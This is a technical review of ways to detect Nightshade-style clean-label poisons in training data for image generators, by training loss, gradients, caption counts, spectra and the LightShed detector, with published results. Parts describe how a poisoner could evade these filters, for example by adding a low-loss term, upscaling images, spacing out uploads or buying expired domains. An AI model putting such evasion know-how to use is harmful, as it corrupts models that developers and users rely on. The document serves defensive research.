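Han and colleagues also compared SAGE with two methods that use no verified examples, testing them against four backdoor attacks with true labels. Activation clustering splits each class into two groups by their features and removes the smaller group. SPECTRE estimates the normal spread of features in each class and removes the images that deviate most from it. The table shows how often each attack still succeeded after each method.

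| Attack | No defence | SAGE | Activation clustering | SPECTRE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Narcissus | 91% | 13% | 4% | 12% |
| Wicked-BadNets | 90% | 27% | 89% | 90% |
| Wicked-Blended | 94% | 46% | 94% | 56% |
| Wicked-SIG | 94% | 34% | 94% | 76% |

The two methods that used no examples worked against Narcissus but were erratic or useless against the other attacks. These results suggest that outlier detection alone is unreliable, even in a small dataset with clean labels and a shared trigger.

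A scraper would find SAGE's verified set hard to reproduce. When the clean examples were drawn at random instead of two from each class, SAGE wrongly removed 1,500 to 2,200 clean images instead of about 200. No small set can cover the many thousands of concepts in a web collection. It is also difficult to confirm that an image is clean. Han and colleagues cite an earlier study in which 48 professional annotators missed more than 86 percent of poisons of this kind. Confirmed Nightshade poisons are easier to get, because anyone can run the free tool on clean photographs.

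The method also assumes that poisons resemble one another. In the CIFAR-10 tests, both confirmed poisons came from the class that the attacker had altered. Nightshade users can choose any pair of concepts, and two examples of dogs shifted towards cats may not help find handbags shifted towards forks. Han and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker could deliberately vary the poisons, though this would weaken them somewhat. They did not test this or any other adaptive attack.

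### When embeddings decide what enters the dataset

Some pipelines already select images by their position in feature space. Gupta and Passerone describe how the developers of DINOv2, a recognition network, built its training set. The developers started with trusted images from sources such as ImageNet, computed vectors for 1.2 billion web images, and kept those most similar to the trusted ones, which left 142 million. Like outlier removal, this method fails to exclude a poisoned photograph that the selecting network still represents as a typical dog, because its vector lies close to those of ImageNet's dogs. An attacker could also perturb an unsuitable image to move its vector closer to the trusted set.

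Gupta and Passerone tested their ImageBind detector, which they would place after a selection step, but did not attack the selection step itself. Of the four classifiers they tried, a support vector machine did best. After training on 100 images, about half of them altered, it classified the other 900 without a mistake. It also did best on two collections of faces.

The "poisons" in this experiment were images altered to make an already trained classifier give wrong answers. They had no captions, and the researchers did not test whether training on them damages a model. The main attack could change each pixel value by up to 0.1 (about 25 out of 255, assuming the usual 0-to-1 scale), more than three times the limit in Krakover and colleagues' tests. The detector also did well on a simpler attack but less well on Carlini-Wagner, a minimal-change attack that Krakover and colleagues had trouble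 with too. Nightshade's perturbations probably fall between these extremes, because the tool moves the latent as far as it can within an LPIPS limit on visible change.

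## Does training loss give the poisons away?

Filtering by training loss catches about half of Nightshade's poisons if the developer also discards a tenth of the clean images. That is no better than filtering by CLIP's alignment score, although the loss seems better suited to the task because the diffusion network receives the latent and the caption together, and a clean-caption poison is a mismatch between the two.

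### The loss for one image

A developer can compute the training loss for a single image x and caption c, without updating the model:

loss(x, c) = average of ‖f(x_t, t, h) − (x₀ − x₁)‖² over random t and x₁

Here x₀ is the image's latent, x₁ is the noise, and h is the encoded caption. Suppose the model has trained only on clean data and the image is the poisoned photograph of Biscuit. When the blend is nearly all noise, the network relies on the caption and predicts roughly the average latent of dog images. Its loss is then the squared distance between that average and Biscuit's cat-like latent.

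Clean dog images also lie some distance from the average, because dogs, poses and backgrounds vary. If cat-like latents vary as much as dog latents do, a poison's expected loss exceeds a clean dog's by

‖average dog latent − average cat latent‖²

This excess may be small compared with the ordinary variation among dog photographs, because latents preserve layout and colour. At lower noise levels, the network can partly detect the cat-like features in the blend, so the misleading caption matters less.

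High loss is a side effect of how Shan and colleagues make their poisons, although they describe the poisons as designed to incur it. The formula that produces the perturbation only moves the image's latent towards the anchor's, so the size of the loss can vary from image to image.

### Averaging out the noise

A single measurement of the loss depends on the random noise level and noise pattern it uses. *Your Diffusion Model is Secretly a Zero-Shot Classifier* (Li, Prabhudesai and colleagues, 2023) used Stable Diffusion to identify pictures by finding the caption with the lowest loss. For one photograph of a Great Pyrenees dog and one caption, the measured loss varied widely with the noise pattern. Even thousands of measurements did not estimate the loss precisely enough to separate classes reliably.

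Averaging N independent measurements divides the random error by √N, so halving the error takes four times as much computation. *Noise Matters* (2025) reports that using five noise levels instead of one raised a similar classifier's accuracy by around 23 percent. *FrED* (2026), which estimates how training data influence a model, averages over 1,000 noise levels with three noise patterns each, or 3,000 runs of the network per image. *Diffuse to Detect* (2026) uses a method that takes less computation to find faulty computer chips. It measures every chip at the same evenly spaced, medium noise levels, so differences in noise level cannot affect the ranking.

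Li and colleagues needed 18 seconds on a consumer graphics card to classify one pet photograph among 37 breeds. This took about 2,050 runs, or 9 milliseconds each. At that speed, 50 measurements of one image would take just under half a second.

Comparing two captions for the same image gives a much steadier result. If both captions get the same noise patterns, most of the random error cancels. A developer could use this to measure how much the caption helps:

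gain = loss(x, empty caption) − loss(x, caption)

The word "dog" should lower the loss for a clean photograph of a dog, but lower it less, or even raise it, for a cat-like latent. Subtracting the loss with the caption from the loss without it also removes much of the effect of how hard the image is to predict, since dense foliage is hard to predict with or without a caption. *Diffusion Classifiers Understand Compositionality, but Conditions Apply* (2025) applies the same kind of comparison to Stable Diffusion 3, whose training objective resembles Qwen-Image's. Shan and colleagues tested only the plain loss, so nobody knows how much better the difference in loss would work against Nightshade.

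### What the loss filter caught

Shan and colleagues scored images with a clean pretrained model and removed those with the highest loss. At a threshold that flagged 10 percent of clean images, the filter had a recall of 47 percent and a precision of 73 percent. These rates imply that more than a third of the test images were poisons, a far higher share than in any realistic crawl.

Filtering by training loss left about 159 of the 300 poisons per concept, and the attack's success rate fell by less than 5 percentage points. The loss filter had the same recall as the alignment filter, but the results do not show whether the two caught the same images. A loss filter also missed more than half of the falsely captioned images that Wu and colleagues tested.

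Shan and colleagues attribute the weak result to the clean data, which are so varied and noisy that many ordinary images have a high loss too. An image's caption may be wrong or useless, like the art-print title on MONET's picture of a desk, or its subject may be so rare that the model has hardly learned it. Removing such images would probably harm the model, because unusual examples help it draw unusual things.

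Filtering by training loss could even help the attacker. Suppose the filter removes 47 percent of the poisons for an obscure breed of dog, but also 40 percent of the clean photographs, because the model has not learned the breed well. The attacker then needs only about 13 percent more poisons than with no filter. If the filter removed just 10 percent of the clean photographs, the attacker would need about 70 percent more. If it removed more than 47 percent of them, the attacker would need fewer poisons than with no filter. A developer could avoid this by setting a separate threshold for each concept that has enough images to set one.

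The filter also works only if the model that computes the loss has not learned the poison. A model that already draws cats for "dog" would assign a low loss to a cat-like latent with a dog caption. Splitting a new crawl in half and scoring each half with a model trained on the other would not solve this, because both halves would contain about the same share of poisons. An older model is safer if its training data predate the attack and it uses the same image encoder as the new generator.

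### Where in the noise and the image is the signal?

The plain average may give too little weight to the measurements that matter most, those at high noise, where the network relies heavily on the caption. Many older generators, including SDXL, predict the noise x₁ instead of the difference x₀ − x₁. For a given blend, an error in the predicted noise is t times the corresponding error in the difference, so the squared error is t² times as large. At 90 percent noise, t is 0.1, so the measurement counts for a hundredth as much as it would if the network predicted the difference. (Older models blend picture and noise slightly differently, but the effect is similar.) This underweighting may partly explain the filter's low recall, and a developer could correct it by weighting the noise levels differently.

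*When and Where do Data Poisons Attack Textual Inversion?* (Styborski, Lyu et al., 2025) measured the loss of Stable Diffusion 1.5 at 21 noise levels on 1,000 clean images from LAION-Aesthetics and 1,000 poisoned ones. The poison, ADM+, raised the loss at low and medium noise levels but not at zero noise or at high levels. Unlike Nightshade, however, ADM+ changes images specifically to maximise the noise-prediction loss.

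Their encoder attack is closer to Nightshade because it also moves an image's latent towards that of an unrelated picture, but it limits how much each pixel value can change instead of using LPIPS. They tested it on textual inversion, which teaches a finished model a new word from a few pictures by training only the numbers that represent that word. The table shows how similar the original pictures were to those the model then generated, as measured by the recognition network DINOv2 (higher is better).

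| Training images | Normal training | Noisiest 40 percent of steps only | Loss from the object only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 0.46 | 0.50 | 0.47 |
| ADM+, raises the loss | 0.10 | 0.25 | 0.30 |
| ADM−, lowers the loss | 0.33 | 0.27 | 0.43 |
| Encoder attack | 0.10 | 0.12 | 0.29 |

Training only at high noise levels weakened ADM+ but barely helped against the encoder attack. Training on clean images still worked well under the same restriction, so those noise levels retain enough information to learn an object. The encoder attack's false content seems to persist under heavy noise. A detector for Nightshade should probably include high noise levels, even though a detector tuned on ADM+ could ignore them.

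The ADM− row shows that a perturbation can do some harm while lowering the loss, so an adaptive attacker might add a similar term to Nightshade's formula to get past a loss filter. But ADM− did much less damage than ADM+, and the experiment did not test whether a low-loss poison could turn one concept into another.

The last column shows how much of the poison acts through the background. When Styborski and colleagues counted only the loss on the object itself, the score under the encoder attack rose from 0.10 to 0.29. Normal training on clean images mainly reduced the loss on the object, but on poisoned images it reduced the loss inside and outside the object by the same proportion. They attribute this to the attacks adding up errors over the whole image, so that every region receives some of the perturbation. Nightshade's distance formula also adds up errors over the whole image, but its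 LPIPS limit may distribute the changes less evenly.

A high background loss alone is a poor warning sign, because clean images have it too. Fathi, Ayar and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Diffusion Classifiers Decide?*, found that the background contributed more error than the object at every noise level. They also tested Stable Diffusion 2 on pictures of several objects, each paired with a correct caption and one that was wrong about a single object. The correct caption had the lower loss 95 percent of the time when the error concerned the largest object, but only 59 percent when it concerned a smaller one, little better than guessing. A CLIP model chose correctly 99.7 and 77 percent of the time in the same two cases. If Biscuit is a small figure on a wide beach, the word "dog" may therefore have little effect on the total loss. The developer could measure how much the caption lowers the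 loss inside and outside the dog's outline, but would need another program to find the outline.

### How far does personalisation resemble pretraining?

Textual inversion differs from pretraining in ways that make the poisons look stronger. One of the two collections that Styborski and colleagues used had only five pictures per object, and in the poisoned runs every picture was poisoned. A web-scale attack might alter 2 percent of a concept's images. Textual inversion also leaves the network unchanged, while pretraining adjusts all its parameters.

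The loss measurements on LAION images are more relevant to a scraper than the training results, because they come from a pretrained model before any personalisation. Tests with LoRA, which adds small trainable layers to the network, provide some further evidence on the encoder attack. The attack still lowered the similarity from 0.35 to 0.11, while the other poisons did much less damage.

The choice of scoring model also matters. On the five-picture collection, encoder-attack images made with Stable Diffusion 1.5 lowered the similarity from 0.41 to 0.09 in Stable Diffusion 2.1, but only from 0.35 to 0.30 in SDXL. Styborski and colleagues are unsure why. SDXL's retrained encoder is a plausible reason, though Nightshade images made with Stable Diffusion 2 still succeeded 78 percent of the time on SDXL. An image with a low loss in one generator may still poison another that has a different encoder.

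### Outliers among gradients

A gradient contains more information than a loss. It has one number for each of the network's parameters, and the training program uses these numbers to adjust the parameters and reduce the error on an image. Two images can have the same loss but quite different gradients, so a poison might have an unusual gradient even if its loss is ordinary.

Shan and colleagues computed gradients for a training set with 1 percent poisons, then applied a one-class support vector machine, which draws a boundary around most of the data and flags whatever lies outside. It caught less than 32 percent of the poisons at a 10 percent false positive rate, worse than the simpler loss filter.

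Random noise levels may be partly to blame. In *Data Attribution for Diffusion Models*, Xie, Li and colleagues (2024) studied a model trained on 10,000 artworks and found that the size of an image's gradient depended heavily on the noise level drawn for it. They then took 500 training images that appeared to have almost no influence on a particular test image and recalculated each one's influence at the noise level that gives it the largest gradient. The images rose in the ranking by an average of 4,287 places. If the detector drew a different noise level for each image, it may have sorted images partly by noise level instead of content.

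Using the same noise levels for every image and scaling all gradients to the same length would reduce this problem. A developer could then look for groups of gradients that point the same way, since consistency makes Nightshade's poisons strong. An outlier detector may miss such a group, just as density methods miss poisons that cluster together. The approach is untested on Nightshade and would take a lot of computation. SDXL has 2.6 billion parameters, so its gradient for one image has 2.6 billion numbers, and the detector would have to compress it.

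### Watching the loss during training

Training already computes a loss for every image, so recording it takes almost no extra computation. But whether a poison's loss stands out depends on when it is recorded. Early in training from scratch, the model cannot yet distinguish dogs from cats, so a poison's loss looks normal. Later, the model may have learned the false association, and the loss looks normal again. The best time to record the loss is when a developer updates a clean model with new data, the first time the model trains on each image.

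One such measurement is too noisy to judge an image, but the average for a concept might still reveal an attack. The bell-curve estimate used for alignment scores puts the poisons' losses about 1.2 standard deviations above those of clean images. If 2 percent of the images captioned "dog" were poisons, the word's average loss would rise by 0.024 standard deviations. That shift would be measurable with 240,000 images, where the random error of the average is about 0.002, but could easily be chance with 5,000, where the error is 0.014. Measuring each image's loss only once would make both errors larger. An ordinary change in the kinds of dog pictures people post could also move the average just as much, so the developer would at best learn which word to investigate.

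By then the model may already have learned the poison. In Styborski and colleagues' tests, 1,000 training steps on encoder-attack images did nearly as much damage as 10,000, so stopping early did not help. Training further on clean data removes the effect only slowly. Shan and colleagues poisoned Stable Diffusion 2 with 500 images, then trained it on 200,000 clean samples, and the attack still succeeded 84 percent of the time.

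The remedy that Ding and colleagues found practical is to go back to a copy of the model saved before the attack. This requires saving copies regularly and recording which images the model trained on after each one. It can also be expensive. The first version of Stable Diffusion took about 150,000 hours of processor time and cost about $600,000, so going back to the halfway point of such a run would waste roughly $300,000.

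## What can frequency analysis show?

"Frequency analysis" can refer to two unrelated methods. One counts how often each concept appears in a dataset's captions and looks for words whose share has jumped, which can sometimes point a developer to a word worth investigating. The other measures how quickly brightness varies across the pixels of a single image. It has revealed a regular structure in the perturbations, but only by comparing altered images with their clean originals, which someone scraping images does not have.

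### Counting concepts in captions

An attacker who corrupts "dog" has to add images captioned "dog", which raises the word's count. To see whether a developer would notice, Shan and colleagues drew two random samples of 500,000 pairs from LAION-5B and compared their concept counts, repeating this ten times. On average, the counts of more than 19 percent of the concepts differed by over 30 percent between the samples, even without added poisons. They then calculated that adding 300 poisons to a training set of 1 million pairs would change the concept's count by less than 30 percent for more than 91 percent of the attacked concepts.

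An alarm set at 30 percent would therefore flag about a fifth of clean concepts but fewer than a tenth of attacked ones. This comparison somewhat understates how well the method works, because the attacked concepts were familiar objects and art styles, while the random samples also contained many rare words, whose counts fluctuate more.

The reliability of a frequency comparison depends heavily on sample size. If a concept appears about n times in a random sample, the difference between the counts in two such samples has a standard deviation of about √(2n). The word "alien" appears with 0.0087 percent of the images in LAION-Aesthetic, so a sample of 500,000 contains about 44 of them. The standard deviation of the difference is about 9 images, or 21 percent, and a gap of more than 30 percent arises by chance about one time in six. In a collection of 600 million, "alien" appears about 52,000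 times, and the standard deviation falls to 0.6 percent. Real crawls vary more than this, because one shop may post hundreds of pictures of the same toy alien, but the random error that dominated the test still largely disappears at web scale.

Sampling noise can hide poisons that target rare concepts. An attack on a concept with 5,000 images needs about 100 poisons, a rise of 2 percent, but the difference in image counts between two clean samples of that size also has a standard deviation of 100. A 2 percent rise exceeds three standard deviations only when the concept has more than about 45,000 images.

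Some attacks would raise a word's count by far more than 2 percent. Shan and colleagues' 2 percent average is relative to all the clean images related to a concept, including those whose captions use similar words. If all the poisons' captions contain the targeted word, that word's count can rise by a much larger percentage. The table applies the 2 percent figure to the frequencies the group measured in LAION-Aesthetic.

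| Word | Images with the word | Images with it or a related word | Poisons needed | Rise in the word's count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| neon | 144,000 | 5.6 million | 112,000 | 78% |
| sculpture | 192,000 | 5.9 million | 118,000 | 61% |
| portrait | 1 million | 19.7 million | 394,000 | 39% |
| dragon | 294,000 | 624,000 | 12,500 | 4% |
| alien | 52,000 | 72,000 | 1,400 | 3% |
| fantasy | 240,000 | 282,000 | 5,600 | 2% |

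These are rough extrapolations from a small model. They suggest that counting works best against attacks that are already very hard to carry out, such as one on "neon", and worst against attacks on words with few closely related terms, which need far fewer poisons.

A rise of 3 percent in "alien" would stand out from random error, but not from ordinary changes in what people post. In *TiC-CLIP*, Garg, Farajtabar and colleagues (2023) added dates to 12.7 billion image-text pairs from 2014 to 2022. In the collections they analysed, the mix of nouns in the captions moved further from that of the first period over time. COVID-19 appeared as a new concept, and pictures of masks shifted from masquerade masks to surgical ones. They also found that a filter based partly on CLIP scores favoured older pairs, so a developer who changes filters between two crawls may also change the counts.

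Li and colleagues' TraceGuard filter uses counts as only one of six signals. For each image-text pair, it finds the phrase in the text that is most common across the dataset and records its frequency. Ordinary captions also repeat common objects and stock phrases, so Li and colleagues consider a high count more informative when the same images also have unusual neighbours. Poisoned dog photographs probably don't have unusual neighbours in CLIP's space. The filter also removed pairs from datasets that contained no poisons.

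### Counts by source, account or upload date

A change too small to notice in the total number of images may be obvious in the count for one month or one website. Suppose the 240,000 images captioned "fantasy" had appeared evenly over eight years, or 2,500 a month. If an attacker posted 5,600 poisons in a single month, that month's count would more than triple. A search found no test of monthly or per-website counts on poisoned images, but research on related problems gives some idea of how well they might detect poisons.

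*Temporal Robustness against Data Poisoning* (Wang and Feizi, 2023) argues that dates are useful because an attacker can post any number of poisons but usually cannot backdate them. The paper measures an attack by how early it starts and how long it lasts, not by the number of poisons. Its defence trains separate models on different periods and takes a majority vote, so a short attack corrupts only a few votes. Wang and Feizi tested it on classifying news headlines. An image generator has no single right answer to vote on, but a developer could still use the dates to look for bursts. An attacker could avoid a burst by posting the 5,600 images over two years, which would add only about 9 percent to each month's total.

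Scraped images often lack a reliable date, so Garg and colleagues dated each image-text pair by the earliest monthly Common Crawl snapshot that contained it. These estimates correlated with the true upload dates of 10,000 Flickr images, with some noise.

The image at an old web address can also change. Many datasets list only web addresses and captions, so each user downloads the images again. Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) showed in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* that for $60 an attacker could have bought enough expired domains to control 0.01 percent of LAION-400M. The buyer cannot change the captions in the dataset, but a clean-caption poisoner does not need to.

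The same researchers searched for signs that someone had already done this by looking for domains that had changed owners and now served different images. In CC3M, they found one such domain, whose new owner served advertisements, and in LAION-400M they found none. Changed images alone would have been a useless signal because, by August 2022, 183 million images in LAION-400M had changed, on 4.2 million of its 5.6 million domains. The search would have missed an attacker who posted poisons on a site they had always owned.

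Sources are more useful when a developer already knows which ones to check. In *Anti-AI in the Wild*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) found 564 distinct documents in Common Crawl from three web addresses that Reddit users had identified as running tools against AI crawlers. Those tools generate text and code from a few fixed addresses, whereas anyone can run Nightshade at home and post the results anywhere. Zhang and colleagues cite 250,000 Nightshade downloads in the first five days. If many of the people who downloaded it posted a few images each, no account or domain would stand out.

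Counting by domain can also mislead because people post on sites they do not own. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026) studies how an attacker can poison language models by placing text on other people's websites. Similarly, an artist who uploads altered pictures to a large portfolio site contributes only a tiny share of that site's images. Counting by account would separate the artist from the site's other users, but a scraper may not record the account, and one attacker can open many accounts.

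### How to measure spatial frequency

The second kind of frequency analysis treats an image as a sum of wave patterns. Broad, smooth changes, such as a sky that darkens towards the top, have a low spatial frequency. Fine detail, such as fur, has a high one. The Fourier transform calculates how strong each wave is:

1. Average the red, green and blue values of each pixel to get a grey image g, with width W and height H.
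2. For every pair of whole numbers u and v, calculate F(u, v) = Σ g(x, y)·e^(−2πi(ux/W + vy/H)), summed over all pixels (x, y). The size |F(u, v)| is the strength of the wave that repeats u times across the image and v times down it.
3. Move the lowest frequencies to the centre of the map and take M = log(1 + |F|), so that the strongest waves do not hide the rest.
4. For the radial profile, average M over all points at the same distance from the centre, rounded to a whole number. The result is one curve that runs from coarse structure to fine detail and ignores direction.

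In a row of four pixels with brightness 1, 0, 1, 0, the transform gives strengths of 2, 0, 2, 0. The first number is the total brightness, and the third belongs to the fastest possible alternation. The row 1, 1, 0, 0 has the same total brightness but gives 2, 1.4, 0, 1.4, because its pattern is a slower wave. (The fourth number mirrors the second.)

In most pictures, the radial profile falls steadily from low to high frequencies. Straight edges and shading produce bright spokes in the full map, each at right angles to the edges that cause it.

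### What the spectra of Nightshade images look like

The main evidence comes from *Interpreting Structured Perturbations in Image Protection Methods for Diffusion Models*, a December 2025 study by Michael Martin and two colleagues at the University of California, Davis. They took nine artworks and made four versions of each: clean, altered with Glaze, altered with Nightshade, and altered with Nightshade and then Glaze. They ran these 36 images through LightShed, a trained detector that reconstructs an image's perturbation. They collected another 42 images, half 3D renderings and half digital illustrations, for tests that use only the pixels.

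The team subtracted the clean image's map M from the altered image's map. The changes followed the spokes already present in the picture, whereas random noise would have spread the difference over all directions. In a rendering of a hand, for example, Glaze's changes formed a star along the same directions as the hand's shading. Nightshade's changes to a cube and a tent also followed the pictures' axes. The limit on visible change may explain this, because people are less likely to notice a small change where a picture already has edges and texture.

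The results are less clear about which frequencies change. In the difference maps for the cube, each tool alone slightly weakened the lowest frequencies and added a little fine detail. But in the cube's radial profile, both tools strengthened the low frequencies, Nightshade more than Glaze. The study does not reconcile these results, though both come from the same kind of spectrum. Nightshade's profile also rose more sharply at the highest frequencies, and applying Glaze afterwards softened that rise.

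The Davis team also mapped LightShed's internal features in two dimensions, placing images with similar features close together. The images clustered by content, so all four versions of an artwork stayed together. Within each cluster, the clean and Nightshade versions formed separate subgroups, while the Glaze versions overlapped with those altered by both tools. The subject of the picture influenced the features more than the perturbation did, even though the network was trained to suppress image content. This is another reason to compare a suspect image only with similar ones.

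LightShed's encoder responded most strongly to the perturbation in its second and especially its third layer, and weakly in its fourth and fifth. A few channels in the third layer produced noisy patterns for altered images and smooth ones for clean images. A developer who reuses an existing network as a detector might therefore get better results with features from its middle layers than with its final output, though the study examined only LightShed.

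The study gives detection rates of 93.8 percent for Nightshade, 50 percent for Glaze and 100 percent for the two combined. The first rate cannot come from the nine Nightshade images, since eight out of nine is 89 percent. It appears to come from a separate experiment, in which the team overlaid six kinds of noise on a single clean picture, using six masks and eight strengths. That gives 48 combinations for each kind of noise, and 45 out of 48 is 93.8 percent. These rates are therefore weak evidence of how often LightShed would detect Nightshade in varied images.

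The sample is also small and narrow. It contains artworks, renderings and illustrations but apparently no ordinary photographs, and the team describes the spectra of only a few pictures in detail. The team kept every version at its original resolution and added no compression. The finding that perturbations follow a picture's structure is plausible, but the team did not measure how strong the effect is or how much it varies.

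### Without the clean original

A scraper has only the altered image's spectrum, without the original to compare it with, and as with reconstruction error, clean pictures vary widely. Suppose, using invented numbers, that fine detail makes up 2 percent of the energy in a photograph of a beach and 10 percent in one of a hedge. A perturbation that adds one percentage point to the beach photograph still leaves it far below the hedge photograph.

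Several detectors work without the original image, but they were built to detect attacks on classifiers or CLIP. *A Mimetic Detector for Adversarial Image Perturbations* (2026) divides the total strength of an image's brightness changes by the overall size of its pixel values. The resulting score is high when a perturbation covers the whole image with very fine noise, because a natural picture changes sharply mostly at edges. A perturbation that follows the picture's own edges should raise the score much less.

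*FeatureLens* (2025) uses more measurements, including the share of energy in low, middle and high frequencies and how evenly the energy is spread. A classifier trained on such measurements could learn combinations that a single threshold would miss. It would need examples of Nightshade images, and might then learn patterns specific to one version of the tool.

Another approach is to use a blurred copy in place of the missing original. *Contrastive Spectral Rectification* (2026) removes the middle and high frequencies from an image x and compares CLIP's vectors before and after:

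C(x) = cosine similarity of f(x) and f(blurred x)

An ordinary photograph of a dog still resembles a dog when blurred, so C stays high. If a perturbation in the fine detail has distorted CLIP's output, blurring removes the perturbation and C drops. Nightshade mostly leaves CLIP's output intact, so C would probably stay high for its poisons too. A developer could replace CLIP with a model that takes the generator's latents as input, and check whether blurring turns a cat-like latent back into a dog-like one. This method is untested, and would work poorly if much of the perturbation lies at low frequencies, as the cube's radial profile suggests.

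### Ordinary images that look suspicious

Many harmless processes also change an image's spectrum. A detector has to distinguish them from poisoning, and some of them may hide a poison's traces:

- **Resizing.** Shrinking an image removes its finest detail, including any rise that Nightshade causes at the highest frequencies, but may leave enough of the perturbation to mislead the generator. Enlarging has its own effects. *Detection of Adversarial Attacks on Super-Resolvers Using Spectral Features* (2026) points out that programs that sharpen enlarged images change the high frequencies by design.
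- **JPEG compression.** JPEG discards fine detail in blocks of eight by eight pixels. The edges between blocks can add energy at regular intervals along the horizontal and vertical axes, where many pictures already have strong spokes.
- **Film grain.** Grain and camera noise add fine detail across the whole image. In the Davis team's overlay experiment, LightShed flagged 77 percent of the images with plain random noise, which contained no poison. It flagged 42 percent when the noise was twice as coarse and none when it was four times as coarse.
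- **AI-generated images.** A generator's decoder enlarges a small latent into a full picture, which can leave a faint repeating pattern. A detector that looks for regular structure might mistake this for a perturbation.

A developer could measure these effects by running Nightshade on a few thousand varied photographs, then resizing and compressing the clean and altered copies in the same ways. Shan and colleagues took an average of 94 seconds to make each poison on one graphics card, so 2,000 poisons would take a little over two days. The developer could then train a classifier on the spectra of some photographs and test it on others, with grainy and AI-generated images among the clean ones.

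## Can a detector trained on the poisoning tools find their output?

A network trained on Nightshade's output can recognise almost every image the tool has altered. In its developers' test, it did so without flagging any clean images. No other published detector performs nearly as well against Nightshade, but this network had already trained on the tool's output, and a determined poisoner can write a different tool.

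Nightshade and Glaze are free so that artists can use them, but scrapers can download them too. A scraper can run either tool on its own clean photographs and keep both versions of each, which gives it thousands of labeled examples for training a detector. Foerster and colleagues built their detector, LightShed, this way and presented it at the USENIX Security conference in August 2025.

### How LightShed works

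The method has four steps:

1. Run the tools on clean images. Subtracting each clean image from its altered copy gives the exact perturbation, δ.
2. Train an autoencoder to take in an image and output only the perturbation. An image generator's autoencoder reproduces the whole picture. This one has to leave out the dog, the beach and the sky, and reproduce only what the tool added. Its output is an estimate, δ̂, which for a clean image should be blank.
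3. Measure the entropy of δ̂, and flag the image if the entropy exceeds a threshold.
4. Subtract δ̂ from each flagged image, which should leave something close to the original.

The entropy in the third step is

H = −Σ p_i · log₂ p_i

where p_i is the share of pixels in the estimate that have the value i. If every pixel is 0, the entropy is 0 bits. If half the pixels are 0, a quarter are +1 and a quarter are −1, it is 1.5 bits. With a threshold of 0.5, an invented figure, the detector would pass the first image and flag the second.

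A high entropy counts as suspicious because the third step compares the estimate with a blank one, and even a regular pattern has more entropy than a blank. This is consistent with LightShed's design, which assumes that perturbations have a lower entropy than ordinary pictures. According to *Interpreting Structured Perturbations in Image Protection Methods for Diffusion Models*, the perturbations are more regular than the images that contain them, and this regularity lets the autoencoder learn them.

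This formula depends only on how often each value occurs, so shuffling the pixels of the estimate would not change the result. The threshold therefore cannot distinguish a poison's pattern from film grain or fur. The autoencoder has to separate them by leaving grain and fur out of its estimate.

At Nightshade's 94 seconds per image, making 10,000 pairs would take one graphics card about 11 days. *Off-The-Shelf Image-to-Image Models Are All You Need* (Pleimling, Abdullah and colleagues, 2026) reports that LightShed's developers used pictures from LAION-Aesthetic. The network that Pleimling and colleagues obtained had been trained on the output of Nightshade, Glaze, Mist and MetaCloak. The last two also alter pictures to stop models from learning to imitate them.

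### Why it catches what caption tests miss

The caption of the poisoned photograph of Biscuit is true, and both CLIP and a captioner recognise a dog, so a test that compares meanings finds little mismatch. LightShed instead looks for traces of the program that made the perturbation. It does not use the caption or require information about what the picture shows, which concept the poisoner wants to corrupt, or what other images the dataset contains.

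Those traces exist because Nightshade uses the same process on every image, although the resulting perturbation looks different in each one, as Hanna Foerster explained in Fast Company Middle East's *Can artists really stop AI from stealing their work?*. The tool moves the image's latent towards a target while limiting the visible change, and a network trained on enough examples can learn how this alters the pixels.

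Finding a tool's perturbation in an image does not prove that the image is harmful. LightShed should flag a Nightshade image even if the perturbation has no effect on the encoder of the developer's generator. It also flags images altered with Glaze, which protects a style and is not meant to make a model draw cats when asked for dogs. It should miss dirty-label poisons and pictures with a blended-in logo, because neither contains this kind of perturbation.

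### How good are the published rates?

Foerster and colleagues report that the detector flagged 99.98 percent of Nightshade images (the true positive rate) and no clean images (a false positive rate of zero). The table compares this with the filters that Shan and colleagues tested. It also shows how many poisons each would miss if an attacker posted 4,800, the estimate for a concept with 240,000 clean images.

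| Detector | Recall on Nightshade | FPR | Poisons left out of 4,800 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image-text alignment | 47% | 10% | about 2,540 |
| Training loss | 47% | 10% | about 2,540 |
| Outliers among gradients | under 32% | 10% | over 3,260 |
| LightShed | 99.98% | 0% | about 1 |

The two teams used different test images, but the gap is far too wide for that to explain. To get 4,800 poisons past a detector with LightShed's recall, an attacker would have to post 24 million of them, a hundred times the number of clean images for the concept.

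If the recall figure comes from one test and is not an average of several, it also implies that the test was fairly large. With fewer than 4,000 poisoned images, a single miss would have lowered the rate to 99.97 percent or less. A University of Cambridge press release and the LightShed project's website both call 99.98 percent the detector's accuracy, which would normally include its performance on clean images. LightShed made no errors on those, so the distinction hardly matters here.

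The perfect score on clean images is harder to apply to a crawl, because a detector that raises no false alarms on thousands of images could still have a false-alarm rate high enough to matter across billions.

### Compression and resizing

A scraper rarely receives the exact file that the tool saved, because websites commonly shrink and recompress pictures. Both change the fine detail in which a detector looks for a perturbation. *Interpreting Structured Perturbations* describes LightShed as accurate even after "moderate post-processing", but gives no figures for particular levels of compression or resizing.

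Shrinking an image removes the finest part of a perturbation first. Suppose a perturbation changes four neighbouring pixels by +3, −3, +3 and −3. Halving the image's width averages each pair of pixels, so the changes cancel out. If the changes are instead +3, +3, −3 and −3, the smaller image still contains +3 and −3.

This could make a poison harmless, since the generator also trains on a resized image. But resizing may remove the fine detail that the detector needs and still leave a coarser part of the perturbation that shifts the latent. LightShed seems to depend on fine detail, since it missed the coarsest noise in the Davis team's overlay test.

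That result also suggests a possible way to evade the detector. A poisoner could enlarge an altered picture to four times its width, which makes the perturbation four times as coarse. A detector that examined the picture at full size might find nothing, but much of the original perturbation would return when the curation pipeline shrank the picture for training. The Davis test used synthetic noise on a single picture, so this may not work with real poisons. A scraper can easily guard against it by running the detector on the image at the size the generator will use.

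Training the detector on compressed and resized pairs should also help. The target would be the difference between the two processed copies, so the autoencoder would learn what remains of a perturbation after a website has processed the picture. LightShed's usual output is 512 by 512 pixels, so larger pictures have to be shrunk or cut into tiles, and the training pairs should go through the same step.

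### A laboratory mix and the web

A detector trained on pairs of clean and altered images learns any consistent difference between the two versions, including those the poison did not cause. If the clean copies are old JPEG files and the altered copies are newly saved PNG files, the network may learn to recognise the file format. It would then score very well in the laboratory and fail on images crawled from the web. Saving both copies in the same way prevents this. The developer should also put both versions of a picture in the same set, either training or test, so that the network is never tested on an image whose clean version it trained on.

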